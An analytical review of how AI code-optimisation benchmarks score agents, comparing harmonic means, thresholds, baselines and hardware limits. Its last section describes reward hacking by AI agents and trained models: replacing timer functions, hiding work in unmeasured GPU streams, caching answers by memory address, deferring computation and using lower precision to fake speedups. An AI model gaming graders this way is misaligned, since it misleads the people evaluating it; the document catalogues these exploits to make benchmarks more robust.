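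Each success on GSO's 102 tasks adds 0.98 percentage points to an agent's score. A patch that reaches 90% of the developer's speed scores the same as one that crashes. One remedy is to report the success rate at several thresholds, as Shetty and colleagues did in 2025. With the threshold at zero, where a patch only has to be correct, Claude 4.0 succeeded on 70% of tasks and o4-mini on 45%. At 95%, the threshold for the main score, every agent they tested was below 5%, so the main score barely showed the large difference in how often the two agents wrote correct patches.

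### The SpeedUp Ratio and its harmonic mean

SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. It takes the SpeedUp Ratio (SR) on each of N tasks, the agent's speedup over the expert's, and combines the ratios with a harmonic mean:

score = N / Σ 1/max(SR, 0.001).

The runtime of the base code cancels out of the ratio, so 1/SR is the agent's runtime divided by the expert's, or the agent's relative runtime. The score is the number of tasks divided by the sum of their relative runtimes. A task adds 1 to that sum if the agent's code is as fast as the expert's, 0.5 if it is twice as fast, and 0.1 if it is ten times as fast. Compared with matching the expert, beating the expert on a task can therefore lower the sum by at most 1, while falling behind can raise it by as much as 999, because SR has a floor of 0.001, which caps relative runtime at 1,000.

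If a patch is empty or fails the tests, Ma and colleagues score the task as though the agent had not changed the base code. The SR is then 1 divided by the expert's speedup, subject to the same floor. The table shows the SR that several patches would get on a task where the expert's speedup is 4×.

| Agent's patch | GSO's rule | SR | Cost in SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 8× | Success | 2 | 0.5 |
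| Correct, 4× | Success | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 3.6× | Failure | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Correct, speed unchanged | Failure | 0.25 | 4 |
| Correct, half the speed of the base code | Failure | 0.125 | 8 |
| Fails the tests | Failure | 0.25 | 4 |

A patch that breaks the library carries a smaller penalty here than a correct one that slows it down. The penalty for a broken patch depends entirely on the expert's speedup. It is 1.1 where the expert reached 1.1×, hardly more than for a patch that matches the expert, and 1,000 where the expert reached 1,000× or more. Expert speedups in SWE-fficiency go up to 249,000×, so some tasks do carry the 1,000 penalty.

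### How much one bad task can cost

Imagine an agent that matches the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and hits the floor on the last one. Its score is 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. An agent that ran at a third of the expert's speed on every task would get the same score. Other ways of summarising the first agent's results give a very different impression:

| Summary of 497 tasks at SR 1 and one at the floor | Value |
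|---|---|
| Share of tasks at the expert's speed | 99.8% |
| Median SR | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.986 |
| Harmonic mean with a floor of 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Harmonic mean with a floor of 0.001 | 0.33 |

Even if the agent's code were ten times as fast as the expert's on all 497 other tasks, the score would rise only to 0.47.

Ma and colleagues introduced the floor so that patches with ratios near zero would not dominate the average. Chen and colleagues tested whether it works by calculating each task's share of the total penalty for eight agents on the public leaderboard. The worst task accounted for 6.3–33.6% of an agent's total, the worst five for 31.4–73.1%, and the worst ten for 58.5–82.8%. Ten tasks would account for 2% if all tasks counted equally, so the floor is too low to keep a few tasks from dominating the average.

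The top-ranked of these agents, which uses Claude Opus 4.5, scores 0.225. Its SR on one task is 0.00134, and that task accounts for a third of the sum of 1/SR across all tasks. Matching the expert there, with no other change, would raise its score to 0.34. If it instead received the minimum SR on one task where it had matched the expert, its score would drop to 0.155 and it would fall from first place to third.

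This also weakens one of Ma and colleagues' reasons for preferring the SpeedUp Ratio to a success rate, which is that it leaves room for progress after agents catch up with experts. It does leave room for an agent with no severe failures. But the worst ten tasks account for at least 58.5% of every agent's total, so the agent with Opus 4.5 could not have scored above 0.39 even if its code for the other 488 tasks had taken no time.

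In the paper's results, Gemini 3 Pro's patches fail the tests on 14% of tasks and beat the expert on 47%, while GPT-5's fail on 18% and beat the expert on 46%. Gemini 3 Pro looks slightly better on both measures, but the rule gives it a score of 0.102 and GPT-5 a score of 0.157, probably because Gemini 3 Pro did badly on a few tasks where the expert's gain was enormous.

Steady timings do not prevent such reversals. The scores that three agents received when Ma and colleagues repeated the grading agree closely with one another, but they are far from the ones in the paper's main results:

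| Agent | Main results | Repeated grading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The order of the three agents is reversed. Timing noise cannot be the reason, since it changed the scores by less than 1%. The two sets of scores may come from different attempts by the agents or different versions of the grader.

### Eight agents on two leaderboards

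Chen and colleagues compared eight agents on both GSO and SWE-fficiency. All eight use the OpenHands framework, each with a different model. The table gives their official ranks and scores, and their SWE-fficiency ranks when the floor is raised to 0.5.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency, floor 0.5 | SWE-fficiency tasks with SR above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 (41.2) | 3 (0.155) | 1 | 258 |
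| GPT-5.2 | 2 (27.5) | 4 (0.148) | 2 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 (26.5) | 1 (0.225) | 3 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 (18.6) | 7 (0.102) | 4 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 (14.7) | 5 (0.116) | 7 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 (9.8) | 6 (0.106) | 6 | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 7 (6.9) | 2 (0.157) | 5 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 (3.9) | 8 (0.031) | 8 | 38 |

GSO and SWE-fficiency rank nine of the 28 pairs of models in opposite orders. Five of those nine pairs include GPT-5, which is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. Without GPT-5, only four of the remaining 21 pairs are reversed.

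Some reversals would be likely even if both benchmarks used the same scoring rule, because the tasks are different, each agent's patches come from separate attempts, and a few of the gaps are tiny. For example, GPT-5.2 is ahead of Opus 4.5 by one task on GSO.

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the rules by rescoring the same patches and timings. Counting successes on SWE-fficiency, as GSO does, reduced the reversed pairs from nine to six and raised the rank correlation between the two benchmarks from 0.45 to 0.76. Ranking the agents by the last column of the table also gives six reversals and a correlation of 0.76, so the rescoring probably used an exact match with the expert as its threshold rather than GSO's 95%, though both thresholds might produce the same order. One of the six remaining reversals is between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which differ by one task out of 498, a gap that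 noise could easily produce with an exact-match threshold.

Scoring the available GSO results with SWE-fficiency's rule had the opposite effect, leaving 11 pairs reversed and a rank correlation of only 0.24. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harmonic mean is a sensitive part of the benchmark. This makes sense, particularly for GSO, because one task at the floor weighs even more in a smaller benchmark. An agent that matched the developer on 101 of GSO's tasks and hit the floor on the remaining one would score 0.09.

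They then limited the penalty for each task to 2 by setting a floor of 0.5. Matching the expert gives a penalty of 1, so the worst possible result raises it by 1 and the best lowers it by almost 1. Compared with the official SWE-fficiency ranking, this changed the ranks of six of the eight agents and reversed the order of eight of the 28 pairs. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 moved above Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth.

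The new ranking is also much closer to GSO's. The top four agents are in the same order on both, and only three pairs are reversed, all among Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5. Most of the disagreement between the leaderboards therefore seems to come from a few very low ratios, and less from the different tasks or GSO's lack of partial credit. Eight agents are too few to be confident of this, and GPT-5 alone strongly affects every comparison. Two benchmarks can also agree without either measuring optimisation skill well.

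Chen and colleagues do not claim that 0.5 is the right floor, and it has drawbacks. An agent that submitted nothing would score at least 0.5, and at most about 0.67 because more than half of the reference patches at least double the speed of the base code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.613 falls in that range. With the higher floor, an agent that reaches 45% of the expert's speed also gets the same score as one that breaks the program.

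### The case for severe penalties

One good argument for letting a few bad tasks dominate the score is that the harmonic mean corresponds to total running time. If a company ran each SWE-fficiency workload just often enough for the expert's version to take one second, the experts' code would take 498 seconds in total, and the score would be 498 divided by the agent's total time in seconds. If one workload took 750 seconds because the agent missed the expert's optimisation, the company would care far more about it than about a hundred others that ran 10% slow. A geometric mean or a median would largely hide that slowdown.

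Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean within a task to keep an agent from offsetting a serious regression with an easy win. Chen and colleagues accept that severe penalties are reasonable, but they object that readers cannot tell from the score whether one agent is better across the benchmark or merely avoided a few very bad results.

The argument from total running time depends on how often people run each workload. SWE-fficiency's scoring implicitly weights workloads as if they would all take equal time after the expert's optimisation. For the task where the expert reached a 249,000× speedup, this means assuming nearly three days of running time with the old code for every second with the new code. The floor reduces the three days to about 17 minutes, which is still a strange assumption about ordinary use. Real usage figures would be a better basis for the weights, but benchmark designers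 rarely have them.

The argument about regressions doesn't fit SWE-fficiency very well either, because an agent can hit the score's floor without causing a regression. It only has to leave the code unchanged when the expert made it at least 1,000 times faster. Missing such a gain is a shortcoming, but a company deciding whether to trust an agent with its code would probably worry more about patches that break things, which the SpeedUp Ratio often penalises lightly. Reporting the share of broken patches and the share of slowdowns separately, as Ma and colleagues do, is more useful for that decision than any single average.

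### Averages that leave out failed tasks

HPCAgent-Bench has no expert patch to set a target for each kernel, so its score is based on the speedup over a baseline. Budanaz and colleagues time each program on several inputs and divide the baseline's median runtime by the program's. They credit the result only if a rank test gives a p-value below 0.1. Otherwise the speedup on that input counts as 1. The task score is the geometric mean over the inputs, and the overall score is the geometric mean over the tasks that the agent solved:

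score = (S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₖ)^(1/k), where k is the number of solved tasks.

The test counts clear slowdowns as well as clear speedups. Because it always checks the direction in which the medians differ, it should find a false difference in about one in five pairs of equally fast programs. These false differences do little harm because they are about as small as the noise and roughly cancel out. Real gains that are too small to detect count as no change, so the score slightly understates the work of an agent that makes many small improvements.

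A geometric mean treats gains and losses symmetrically. If an agent solves 40 kernels, making one program ten times faster multiplies the score by 1.06, and making it ten times slower divides the score by the same amount. Even the spread on the kmp kernel, where Qwen3.8-27B's fastest program was 195 times as fast as its slowest, would change a 40-kernel score by only about 14%, so no single task can dominate the score as it can in SWE-fficiency.

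This score leaves unsolved tasks out of the average, so an agent that fails on tasks where large speedups are hard to get can score higher than one that solves them. PERFOPT-Bench also averages speedups over valid results. On that benchmark, OpenCode with Opus 4.7 averaged 7.4× over all 12 tasks, including a speedup of only 1.28× on the task about build settings. If it had broken the program on that task, its average would have been 8.7×.

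GLM-5.1 has the highest average in PERFOPT-Bench, 9.9×, but it produced valid results on only ten of the twelve tasks and did not have the best result on any of them. Cui and colleagues warn that its average is not directly comparable with the others. Whether GLM-5.1 beats Opus 4.7 on the same ten tasks depends on which two are missing. If they are the two on which Opus gained least, Opus is ahead with an average of 10.3×. For any other pair, GLM-5.1 stays ahead, and Opus's average could be as low as about 6×.

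Counting a missing result as 1×, as if the agent had left the code alone, avoids the need to know which tasks are missing. It changes the ranking considerably:

| Agent stack | Valid tasks | Average over valid tasks | Average with missing tasks at 1× |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GLM-5.1 | 10 | 9.9× | 6.8× |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 11 | 9.2× | 7.6× |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 12 | 8.2× | 8.2× |
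| OpenCode with Opus 4.7 | 12 | 7.4× | 7.4× |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6.7× | 6.7× |

GLM-5.1 falls from first to fourth, and Codex with GPT-5.5 takes the lead. With one attempt per task, these gaps are still too small to establish an order, but the first three stacks now appear in exactly the reverse order. Cui and colleagues also count the tasks each stack wins. Each GPT-5.5 stack wins four, and GLM-5.1 wins none. A count of wins ignores the size of the gaps and depends on which other stacks take part. Without one GPT-5.5 stack in the comparison, the other might have won several more tasks.

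To account for missing tasks, Budanaz and colleagues report the success rate next to the speedup score, and when they compare two setups, they use only the kernels that both solved. This makes the speed comparison fair for those kernels but excludes any that only one setup solved, which may be the most important difference between the setups. They therefore also report how many kernels each setup solved that the other did not.

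## What an agent's code is compared with: baselines, expert patches and hardware limits

Every scoring rule compares the agent's code with something else, and the same program can look excellent by one comparison and poor by another. Suppose an agent's program takes 10 milliseconds:

| Compared with | Comparison runtime | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised base code | 100 ms | 10× speedup |
| Base code with better compiler settings | 25 ms | 2.5× speedup |
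| An expert's version | 8 ms | 80% of the expert's speed |
| The shortest time the hardware allows | 5 ms | Twice the minimum time |

### A slow baseline makes every speedup larger

An agent needs little skill to beat a baseline that nobody tried to make fast. The programs in PERFOPT-Bench are slow by design, so an average speedup of 8× on them shows much less skill than an 8× speedup over a well-tuned library.

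Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, tested how well speedup measures the quality of the final code. Their benchmark, from the chip maker Nvidia, has 235 kernels taken from 124 AI models. Each kernel has a PyTorch reference program meant to be readable and portable, not fast. Agents optimised the kernels, and the researchers compared each solution's speedup over the reference with how far its running time was from the shortest the hardware allows.

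The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10 on logarithmic scales. A solution could be 10× faster than the reference and still take more than ten times the minimum time. The reference must then have taken more than a hundred times the minimum, so the large speedup reflects the reference's slowness as much as the agent's skill.

One of the paper's supporting figures can't be right. The paper reports that solutions with a 3× speedup closed from under 20% to over 80% of the gap between the reference runtime and the hardware limit. A 3× speedup removes two thirds of the reference runtime, and the gap can't be larger than that whole runtime, so such a solution must close at least 67% of the gap.

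A slow baseline can raise agents' scores without changing their ranking. If every agent solves the same tasks and the score is a geometric mean of speedups, doubling one task's baseline runtime raises every agent's score by the same factor. The ranking can change if agents solve different tasks or the benchmark uses an arithmetic mean. In every case, the measured speedup depends on the baseline.

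### Expert patches as targets

An expert's patch shows how much room for improvement the base code left. In a blog post about SWE-fficiency, OpenHands (2026) gives the example of an expert who makes a function 10× faster and an agent that makes it 1.1× faster. A rule that accepts any speedup would count the agent's patch as a success. This is a good argument against such a rule, but not against every pass/fail score. GSO would reject the patch because it reaches only 11% of the expert's speed.

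The target is harder to reach when the developer optimized the code more thoroughly. In the Pillow task, the developer had added only a simple check, and o4-mini succeeded with a more thorough change. Shetty and colleagues also describe a task about `ufunc.at`, a NumPy function, where the developers had written new C++ routines with better memory access. o4-mini wrapped the old function in Python code and failed. Opt@1 gives both tasks the same weight.

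Opt@1 also gives agents no extra credit for beating an expert's patch, and SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean gives only a limited amount.

### Current scores on the two leaderboards

Scores on GSO have risen quickly, but a single agent could still score much higher. The best agent scored below 5% when the benchmark came out in 2025. According to the winter update from GSO (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%.

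The latest figures come from a Stanford lab's collection of task-by-task results for the benchmark by Shetty and colleagues, as of 28 July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 44.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting with 42.4% and GPT-5.5 with 40.2%.

The collection seems to leave out tasks with no recorded result. Opus 4.6's 42.4% matches 42 successes on 99 tasks. Out of all 102 tasks, 42 successes would be 41.2%, which is the score Chen and colleagues recorded in April. On the full benchmark, the top three agents would then have 45, 42 and 41 successes, which is too close to rank them. The official GSO leaderboard also has a second column of scores with penalties for suspected cheating, and these may be lower.

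It is less clear which model scores highest on SWE-fficiency, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 0.225, among the eight agents that Chen and colleagues compared as of 30 April 2026. The results site LLM Stats has since listed a score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3, in an entry last updated in June 2026. MiniMax reported that score itself, and nobody has verified it.

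### How many targets at least one agent has reached

Agents fail on different tasks, so a group of them may reach far more of the expert targets than any single agent. Chen and colleagues looked at ten public submissions for each of the 450 replay-valid tasks in GSO and SWE-fficiency.

| Replay-valid tasks | GSO | SWE-fficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 39 | 411 | 450 |
| At least one submission matches or beats the reference patch | 30 (77%) | 354 (86%) | 384 (85%) |
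| No submission reaches the reference patch | 9 (23%) | 57 (14%) | 66 (15%) |

All 450 tasks had at least one correct patch, and 449 had a correct patch that was faster than the base code. A new agent therefore has little room to stand out by solving tasks no other agent has solved.

No single agent comes close to this result. Among the eight agents on both leaderboards, the one that beat the expert most often on SWE-fficiency did so on 259 of the benchmark's 498 tasks. Even if all 259 were among the 411 replay-valid tasks, that would be 63% of them, compared with 86% for the ten submissions together. Chen and colleagues call their estimate optimistic and do not present it as the result of a working system of several agents.

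Taking the best of ten timings also overstates the result through a selection effect. With 3% noise in each runtime, a patch that truly runs at 95% of the reference patch's speed has an 11% chance of appearing to match it. If all ten patches for a task were like this, the chance that at least one would appear to match is

1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69.

SWE-fficiency's timings are probably steadier than this, and the effect matters only where the best patches are close to the reference in speed. Retiming the best patch for each of the 384 tasks would show how many really match the reference.

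### The tasks where every agent falls short

On most of the other 66 tasks, the best patch fell just short of the reference patch's speedup. It reached a median of 85.3% of that speedup on GSO and 87.9% on SWE-fficiency. On 27 of the 57 SWE-fficiency tasks, the best patch reached 90–100% of the reference speedup, and some of these patches would count as successes under GSO's 95% threshold. On nine others, the best patch reached less than half.

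Individual attempts still often failed. Of the ten submissions' 660 attempts at these tasks, 160 failed the tests or other validation, three did not finish, and 46 were correct but no faster than the base code.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether agents fell short because they chose a different kind of optimisation from the expert. They had GPT-5.5 sort the patches into broad categories, such as a better algorithm or better use of memory, and checked the labels by hand. In 32 tasks, the best patch was in the same category as the expert's and reached a median of 89.8% of the reference speedup. In another 32, it was in a different category and the median was 81.1%. The last two patches had no visible optimisation.

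The researchers conclude that agents often find a useful idea but don't apply it broadly or carefully enough, and that strategy is not the main problem. The evidence for this is weak, because they studied only tasks where every agent fell short. If agents that choose the expert's strategy usually reach the expert's speed, most of those successes will be among the 384 tasks the analysis left out. The strategy categories are also very broad, so two patches that both improve an algorithm may have little else in common.

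Chen and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks may need stronger reference targets. One simple approach would be to replace each reference patch with the fastest correct patch found so far. But the target would then keep changing, and a lucky timing or an undetected cheat could become the new standard.

### What a roofline bound calculates

A hardware limit is a target that does not move when someone writes better software. The usual way to calculate one is a *roofline bound*, which counts the arithmetic a program must do and the data it must move to or from main memory. It then assumes that the chip does both at its maximum rate, and at the same time:

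minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / memory bandwidth).

The larger time sets the limit because the program can't finish until both the arithmetic and the data transfer are done. Consider an imaginary chip that performs 100 trillion operations and moves 2 trillion bytes per second:

| Kernel | Operations | Bytes moved | Time for arithmetic | Time for data | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
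| Add two lists of a billion 32-bit numbers | 1 billion | 12 billion | 0.01 ms | 6 ms | 6 ms |
| Multiply two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices of 16-bit numbers | 2 trillion | 0.6 billion | 20 ms | 0.3 ms | 20 ms |

If an agent's addition kernel takes 6.5 milliseconds, it is already almost as fast as this chip allows, and faster arithmetic would not help. Memory limits the speed of any kernel that does fewer than 50 operations per byte on this chip, and arithmetic limits any kernel that does more.

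### Deriving the limit for real kernels

Lin and colleagues calculate such limits with a tool called SOLAR, in three steps:

1. The tool runs the PyTorch reference program and records each operation and the shapes of its inputs and outputs.
2. It translates the operations into a standard mathematical notation that makes the amount of arithmetic explicit. If it meets an unfamiliar operation, a language model writes a translation, and the tool checks it by comparing the results with PyTorch's.
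3. It counts the operations and bytes for the whole kernel and applies the roofline formula. It assumes that the program can combine steps instead of sending every intermediate result to main memory and back.

One example is a kernel from the Jamba language model that multiplies matrices and adds another array to the result. It has to move about 126 million bytes and does 427 operations per byte, or about 54 billion in all. Nvidia's B200 processor can move 8 trillion bytes per second, so moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, so it sets the limit, which SOLAR calculates as 0.06 milliseconds.

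*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to Huawei's Ascend 910B2, another AI accelerator. The benchmark has 53 operations and 1,060 test cases. The chip's cores have a unit for matrix arithmetic, a unit for other arithmetic and four paths for moving data, which can all work at the same time. The researchers estimate how long each of the six would need at its peak rate and use the longest time as the estimate for the whole kernel.

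These times depend on how a programmer divides the work, for instance into large or small blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore consider many divisions that fit in the small on-chip memories and use the lowest time as the limit. Moving data is the bottleneck in 63% of the test cases and matrix arithmetic in only 11%, so an agent that concentrates on arithmetic will often miss the bottleneck.

### Scoring between a baseline and a limit

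Both benchmarks use the same formula to turn a limit into a score. If T is the runtime of the agent's kernel, B that of the baseline and L the hardware limit, then

score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Because the score still depends on the baseline, it can change when the software improves. Gao and colleagues give the example of a kernel that is 2× as fast as its baseline until a software update reduces the speedup to 1.4×. Assume that the kernel takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50:

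| Measure | Old baseline, 200 µs | New baseline, 140 µs |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 2× | 1.4× |
| Score | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Runtime divided by the limit | 2 | 2 |

The score falls by less than the speedup, but only the last measure stays the same. Lin and colleagues present their benchmark as an alternative to software baselines that can change, yet they keep the scoring baselines private and may replace them with faster ones.

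In the researchers' experiments, agents' solutions had a median score of 0.732 against the PyTorch baseline, which means closing about 63% of the gap between the baseline's runtime and the hardware limit. The researchers plan to use these solutions as the next baseline, so the same code will then score 0.5. Both benchmarks should also report runtime divided by the hardware limit, so that results from different releases can be compared.

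Lin and colleagues support their score by reporting a correlation of 0.98 between it and the share of the gap that a solution closes. This is not independent evidence, because a high correlation is almost guaranteed. If that share is f and the reference is the baseline, the score's formula simplifies to 1 / (2 − f).

The benchmarks combine their task scores differently. SOL-ExecBench takes an ordinary average and gives incorrect kernels zero, so an agent can't benefit from failing a difficult task and no single task can dominate. CANN Bench gives 20 points out of 100 for code that compiles, up to 30 for correct results and up to 50 for speed. A correct kernel that only matches the baseline gets 75 points, so only 25 points reward progress from the baseline to the hardware limit. Gao and colleagues had not yet opened a public leaderboard, so there is little evidence of how well these scores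 separate agents.

### Where hardware limits are loose or wrong

A limit is *loose* if no real program can reach it. Chips may slow down to avoid overheating or drawing too much power, and real programs rarely keep every part of a chip busy all the time. A simple roofline bound can also greatly underestimate data movement, because a chip's small on-chip memory may force a program to fetch the same data repeatedly. Both benchmarks have ways to allow for this, but the resulting limit may still be unattainable.

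Loose hardware limits make scores hard to compare across tasks. Suppose the baseline takes three times the limit on each of two tasks, but the fastest possible kernel takes 1.1 times the limit on one and twice the limit on the other. Those fastest kernels would score 0.95 and 0.67, so an agent that scored 0.67 on the second task would appear to have room for improvement when it had none.

A limit can also be too high, so that a legitimate program beats it. SOLAR uses the shapes of the inputs but not their values, so it can count work that a program avoids when the data is repetitive or mostly zeros. A better algorithm may also need less arithmetic than the formula assumes. Strassen's method, for example, replaces eight multiplications of matrix blocks with seven but needs more additions. In the imaginary example above, it could in principle lower the 20-millisecond limit to a little over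 17.5 milliseconds.

Gao and colleagues state that no real implementation can beat their limit, but elsewhere they list a faulty limit as one possible explanation when a kernel appears to beat it. Another possible explanation is that the agent has exploited the timing, so in both benchmarks such results are a reason to investigate.

This kind of limit works best for kernels, where the necessary work is usually well defined. It would be much harder to calculate for the tasks in GSO and SWE-fficiency. For example, a limit based on Pillow's old code would include the time to decompress every frame in a TIFF file, and o4-mini's patch could easily beat it because counting frames doesn't require decompressing them. To calculate a useful limit, someone would first have to find the least work the task requires, which is much of what the agent is supposed to discover.

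## How agents obtain false speedups from weak graders

A kernel that seems to beat the hardware limit may have a *false speedup*, a measured gain that comes from exploiting the grader or the known test inputs. Researchers also call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of agents that optimise kernels and algorithms, describes it as improving a proxy without improving the true objective. Some false speedups look just like ordinary bugs that happened to score well, although the term "reward hacking" suggests deliberate cheating.

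### Why optimisation tasks invite exploits

A bug-fixing benchmark usually grades a patch as pass or fail, so an agent gains nothing more once its patch passes, but a speedup score has no fixed upper limit. If a real optimization makes a program 3× as fast and a trick with the timer makes it look 300× as fast, an agent that keeps only its highest-scoring draft will keep the trick, and a researcher who publishes only the highest-scoring kernels will publish it.

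Reinforcement learning can make exploits more common, because a model writes many programs and training makes it more likely to write ones like those that scored well. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. The reward was the measured speedup on KernelBench's 250 tasks. When the model found a trick that scored higher than any real optimisation, training made it use that trick more often. Li and colleagues report that they could not anticipate these tricks and discovered them only after training had begun.

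The agent's code also runs during the measurement. A simple grader for kernels runs the reference program, then runs the agent's program on the same inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance. It then times the agent's program over many runs. If the agent's program runs in the same process as the grader, it can read the grader's memory and replace its functions. A patch that only has to pass a correctness test may have this access too, but the agent has less to gain from using it.

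### Changing the clock or escaping it

Python lets a program replace most functions while it is running. A submitted program can replace the PyTorch function that returns the time between two GPU timestamps with one that returns a smaller number, so the kernel appears faster when it is not. When Lin and colleagues ran their own optimising agents on SOL-ExecBench, they caught 134 submissions (3.3%) that had replaced timing functions. This exploit works whenever the grader calls its timing functions without checking that they are still the original ones.

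A program can also do its work where the timer doesn't measure it, without tampering with the timer. A graphics processor takes its jobs from queues called *streams*. It runs the jobs in one stream in order, but jobs in different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench's grader put one timestamp in the main stream before calling the agent's program and another after the call returned. If the program sent its work to a new stream, the main stream had almost nothing to do between the timestamps.

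Suppose the reference program and the agent's program both take 10 milliseconds, but the agent's runs in a separate stream and the timestamps are only 0.05 milliseconds apart. The agent's program will appear 200× as fast. It still finishes the calculation, so its output can pass the correctness check.

Li and colleagues found this exploit in 82 of their model's 250 kernels (32.8%), which gave an apparent overall speedup of 18×. After the team closed this loophole and others, the final average speedup was 3.12×. If 18× was the average over all 250 kernels, and the other 168 averaged about 3.12×, the 82 would have averaged about 48×.

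The median would have been much less misleading than the average. In the final results, the median speedup was 1.42× and a quarter of the kernels exceeded 2.25×. Replacing a random third of those kernels with false speedups of 48× would raise the median only to about 2.25×, but the average to about 18×.

Programmers may use several GPU streams to run independent calculations at the same time, so a timer that measures only the main stream will give the wrong result for these programs even when no one is trying to cheat. In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues flagged 100 submissions (2.5%) for hiding work in streams that the timer did not cover. A few other submissions moved work to background threads or used a PyTorch function that runs tasks in parallel.

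### Doing the work before or after the timed run

When a grader times a program over repeated runs, the program can compute an answer once and reuse it, as some patches did on GSO's draft tests. Lin and colleagues found 67 submissions (1.6%) that saved a result during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs.

To reuse a stored answer, a program must recognise an input it has already processed. Comparing the whole input takes time, so the fastest way is to compare its address in memory. If the grader uses the same array for every run, the address stays the same and the program can return the stored answer.

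A program that reuses a stored answer whenever it sees the same memory address should fail when new data appears at that address, because the stored answer is then wrong. Li and colleagues found that a few such programs passed anyway, because the wrong answer fell within the correctness check's tolerance. For example, if the task is to average a million random numbers between 0 and 1, the answer is always close to 0.5, and the answers for two different sets of numbers typically differ by less than 0.001. A program that returned an old answer would pass any check that allowed an error of 1%.

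To measure how much caching can add to a speedup, Budanaz and colleagues deliberately weakened HPCAgent-Bench by timing programs on fixed inputs. On one short loop, a program by Qwen3.8-27B achieved a 5,309× speedup. It stored its result with the input's address and a few of its values, then returned the stored result when a later input matched these. When the researchers timed the program on new inputs, the speedup was 20×.

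If the baseline had taken 10 milliseconds, a speedup of 5,309× would mean a running time of about 2 microseconds. That is long enough to check an address and a few values, but the actual calculation, at a speedup of 20×, would take 500 microseconds. The program therefore combined a real optimisation with a false speedup that inflated its score about 265 times. Rejecting the program would discard the real optimisation, but accepting the original score would also credit the false speedup.

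Another submission to SOL-ExecBench did its calculation before the timed runs, though it had no obvious code for storing the answer. It used a CUDA graph, which records a series of GPU jobs so that a program can replay them quickly. The recording covers only jobs sent to a particular stream. The agent's kernel went to a different stream, so it ran once during the recording and wrote the correct result, but was not recorded. Each timed replay then did nothing, while the correct result stayed in the output array. A programmer could produce the same false speedup by accident, by forgetting to pass on the right stream.

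A program can also postpone its work until the timer has stopped. Li and colleagues describe a matrix multiplication program that returns an object with the right shape but no result inside. The object stores the two matrices and multiplies them only when the correctness check reads the values, after the timed run is over. The grader therefore checks a real answer but times only the creation of the object. GitHub users, not the researchers, discovered this exploit.

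### Finding the answer in memory

A kernel can pass a correctness check without calculating anything if the right answer is already in its output array. A new array often occupies memory that another calculation has just finished using, with the old contents still there. If those contents include the reference program's answer, a kernel that does nothing will appear correct and extremely fast. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, lists such kernels among the exploits they have commonly seen.

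A similar fault led to a correction in February 2025. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then make them faster. Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401* that the company claimed speedups as high as 10–100× over PyTorch. A Twitter user who looked at the kernels found that some were bogus.

In a correction added to Hackster's article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana AI said its system had used a memory exploit to avoid the correctness check and could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, strengthened its grader and promised to revise its results.

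Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI (2025) later measured how much such exploits affected measured speedups. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, they ran a system of this kind on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13×, which fell to 1.49× after they excluded the tasks open to exploitation. Some of the kernels that used exploits had false speedups of 50–120×.

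Without the tasks open to exploitation, the average improvement over PyTorch fell from 213% to 49%, or 1.49×. The two averages cover different tasks, so the excluded kernels may also have contained some real gains. The 1.49× average also can't be compared directly with the original claim of 10–100×, which described the best results.

### Doing less work than the task requires

The most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench was to calculate with less precise numbers. Lin and colleagues flagged 259 submissions (6.4%) for this. Some, for example, used 16-bit numbers in a task that called for 32-bit ones and converted the result back at the end. The 16-bit numbers take up half the space, and graphics processors can usually multiply them much faster.

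Lower-precision numbers can pass the correctness check because graders have to allow small errors. Even a legitimate optimisation may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. But the standard 16-bit format stores 1.2345678 as 1.234375, an error of about 0.016%. A tolerance of 0.1% would accept that error, although most of the decimal places the task asked for are lost.

Lower precision is sometimes legitimate. Lin and colleagues allow it inside a kernel if the inputs and outputs keep the required types and the result meets a strict tolerance, because some problems don't need all 32 bits. Engineers also trade precision for speed in ordinary work, which may be one reason agents try it so often. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on the accuracy the task requires, so a benchmark with a loose tolerance leaves its task partly unspecified.

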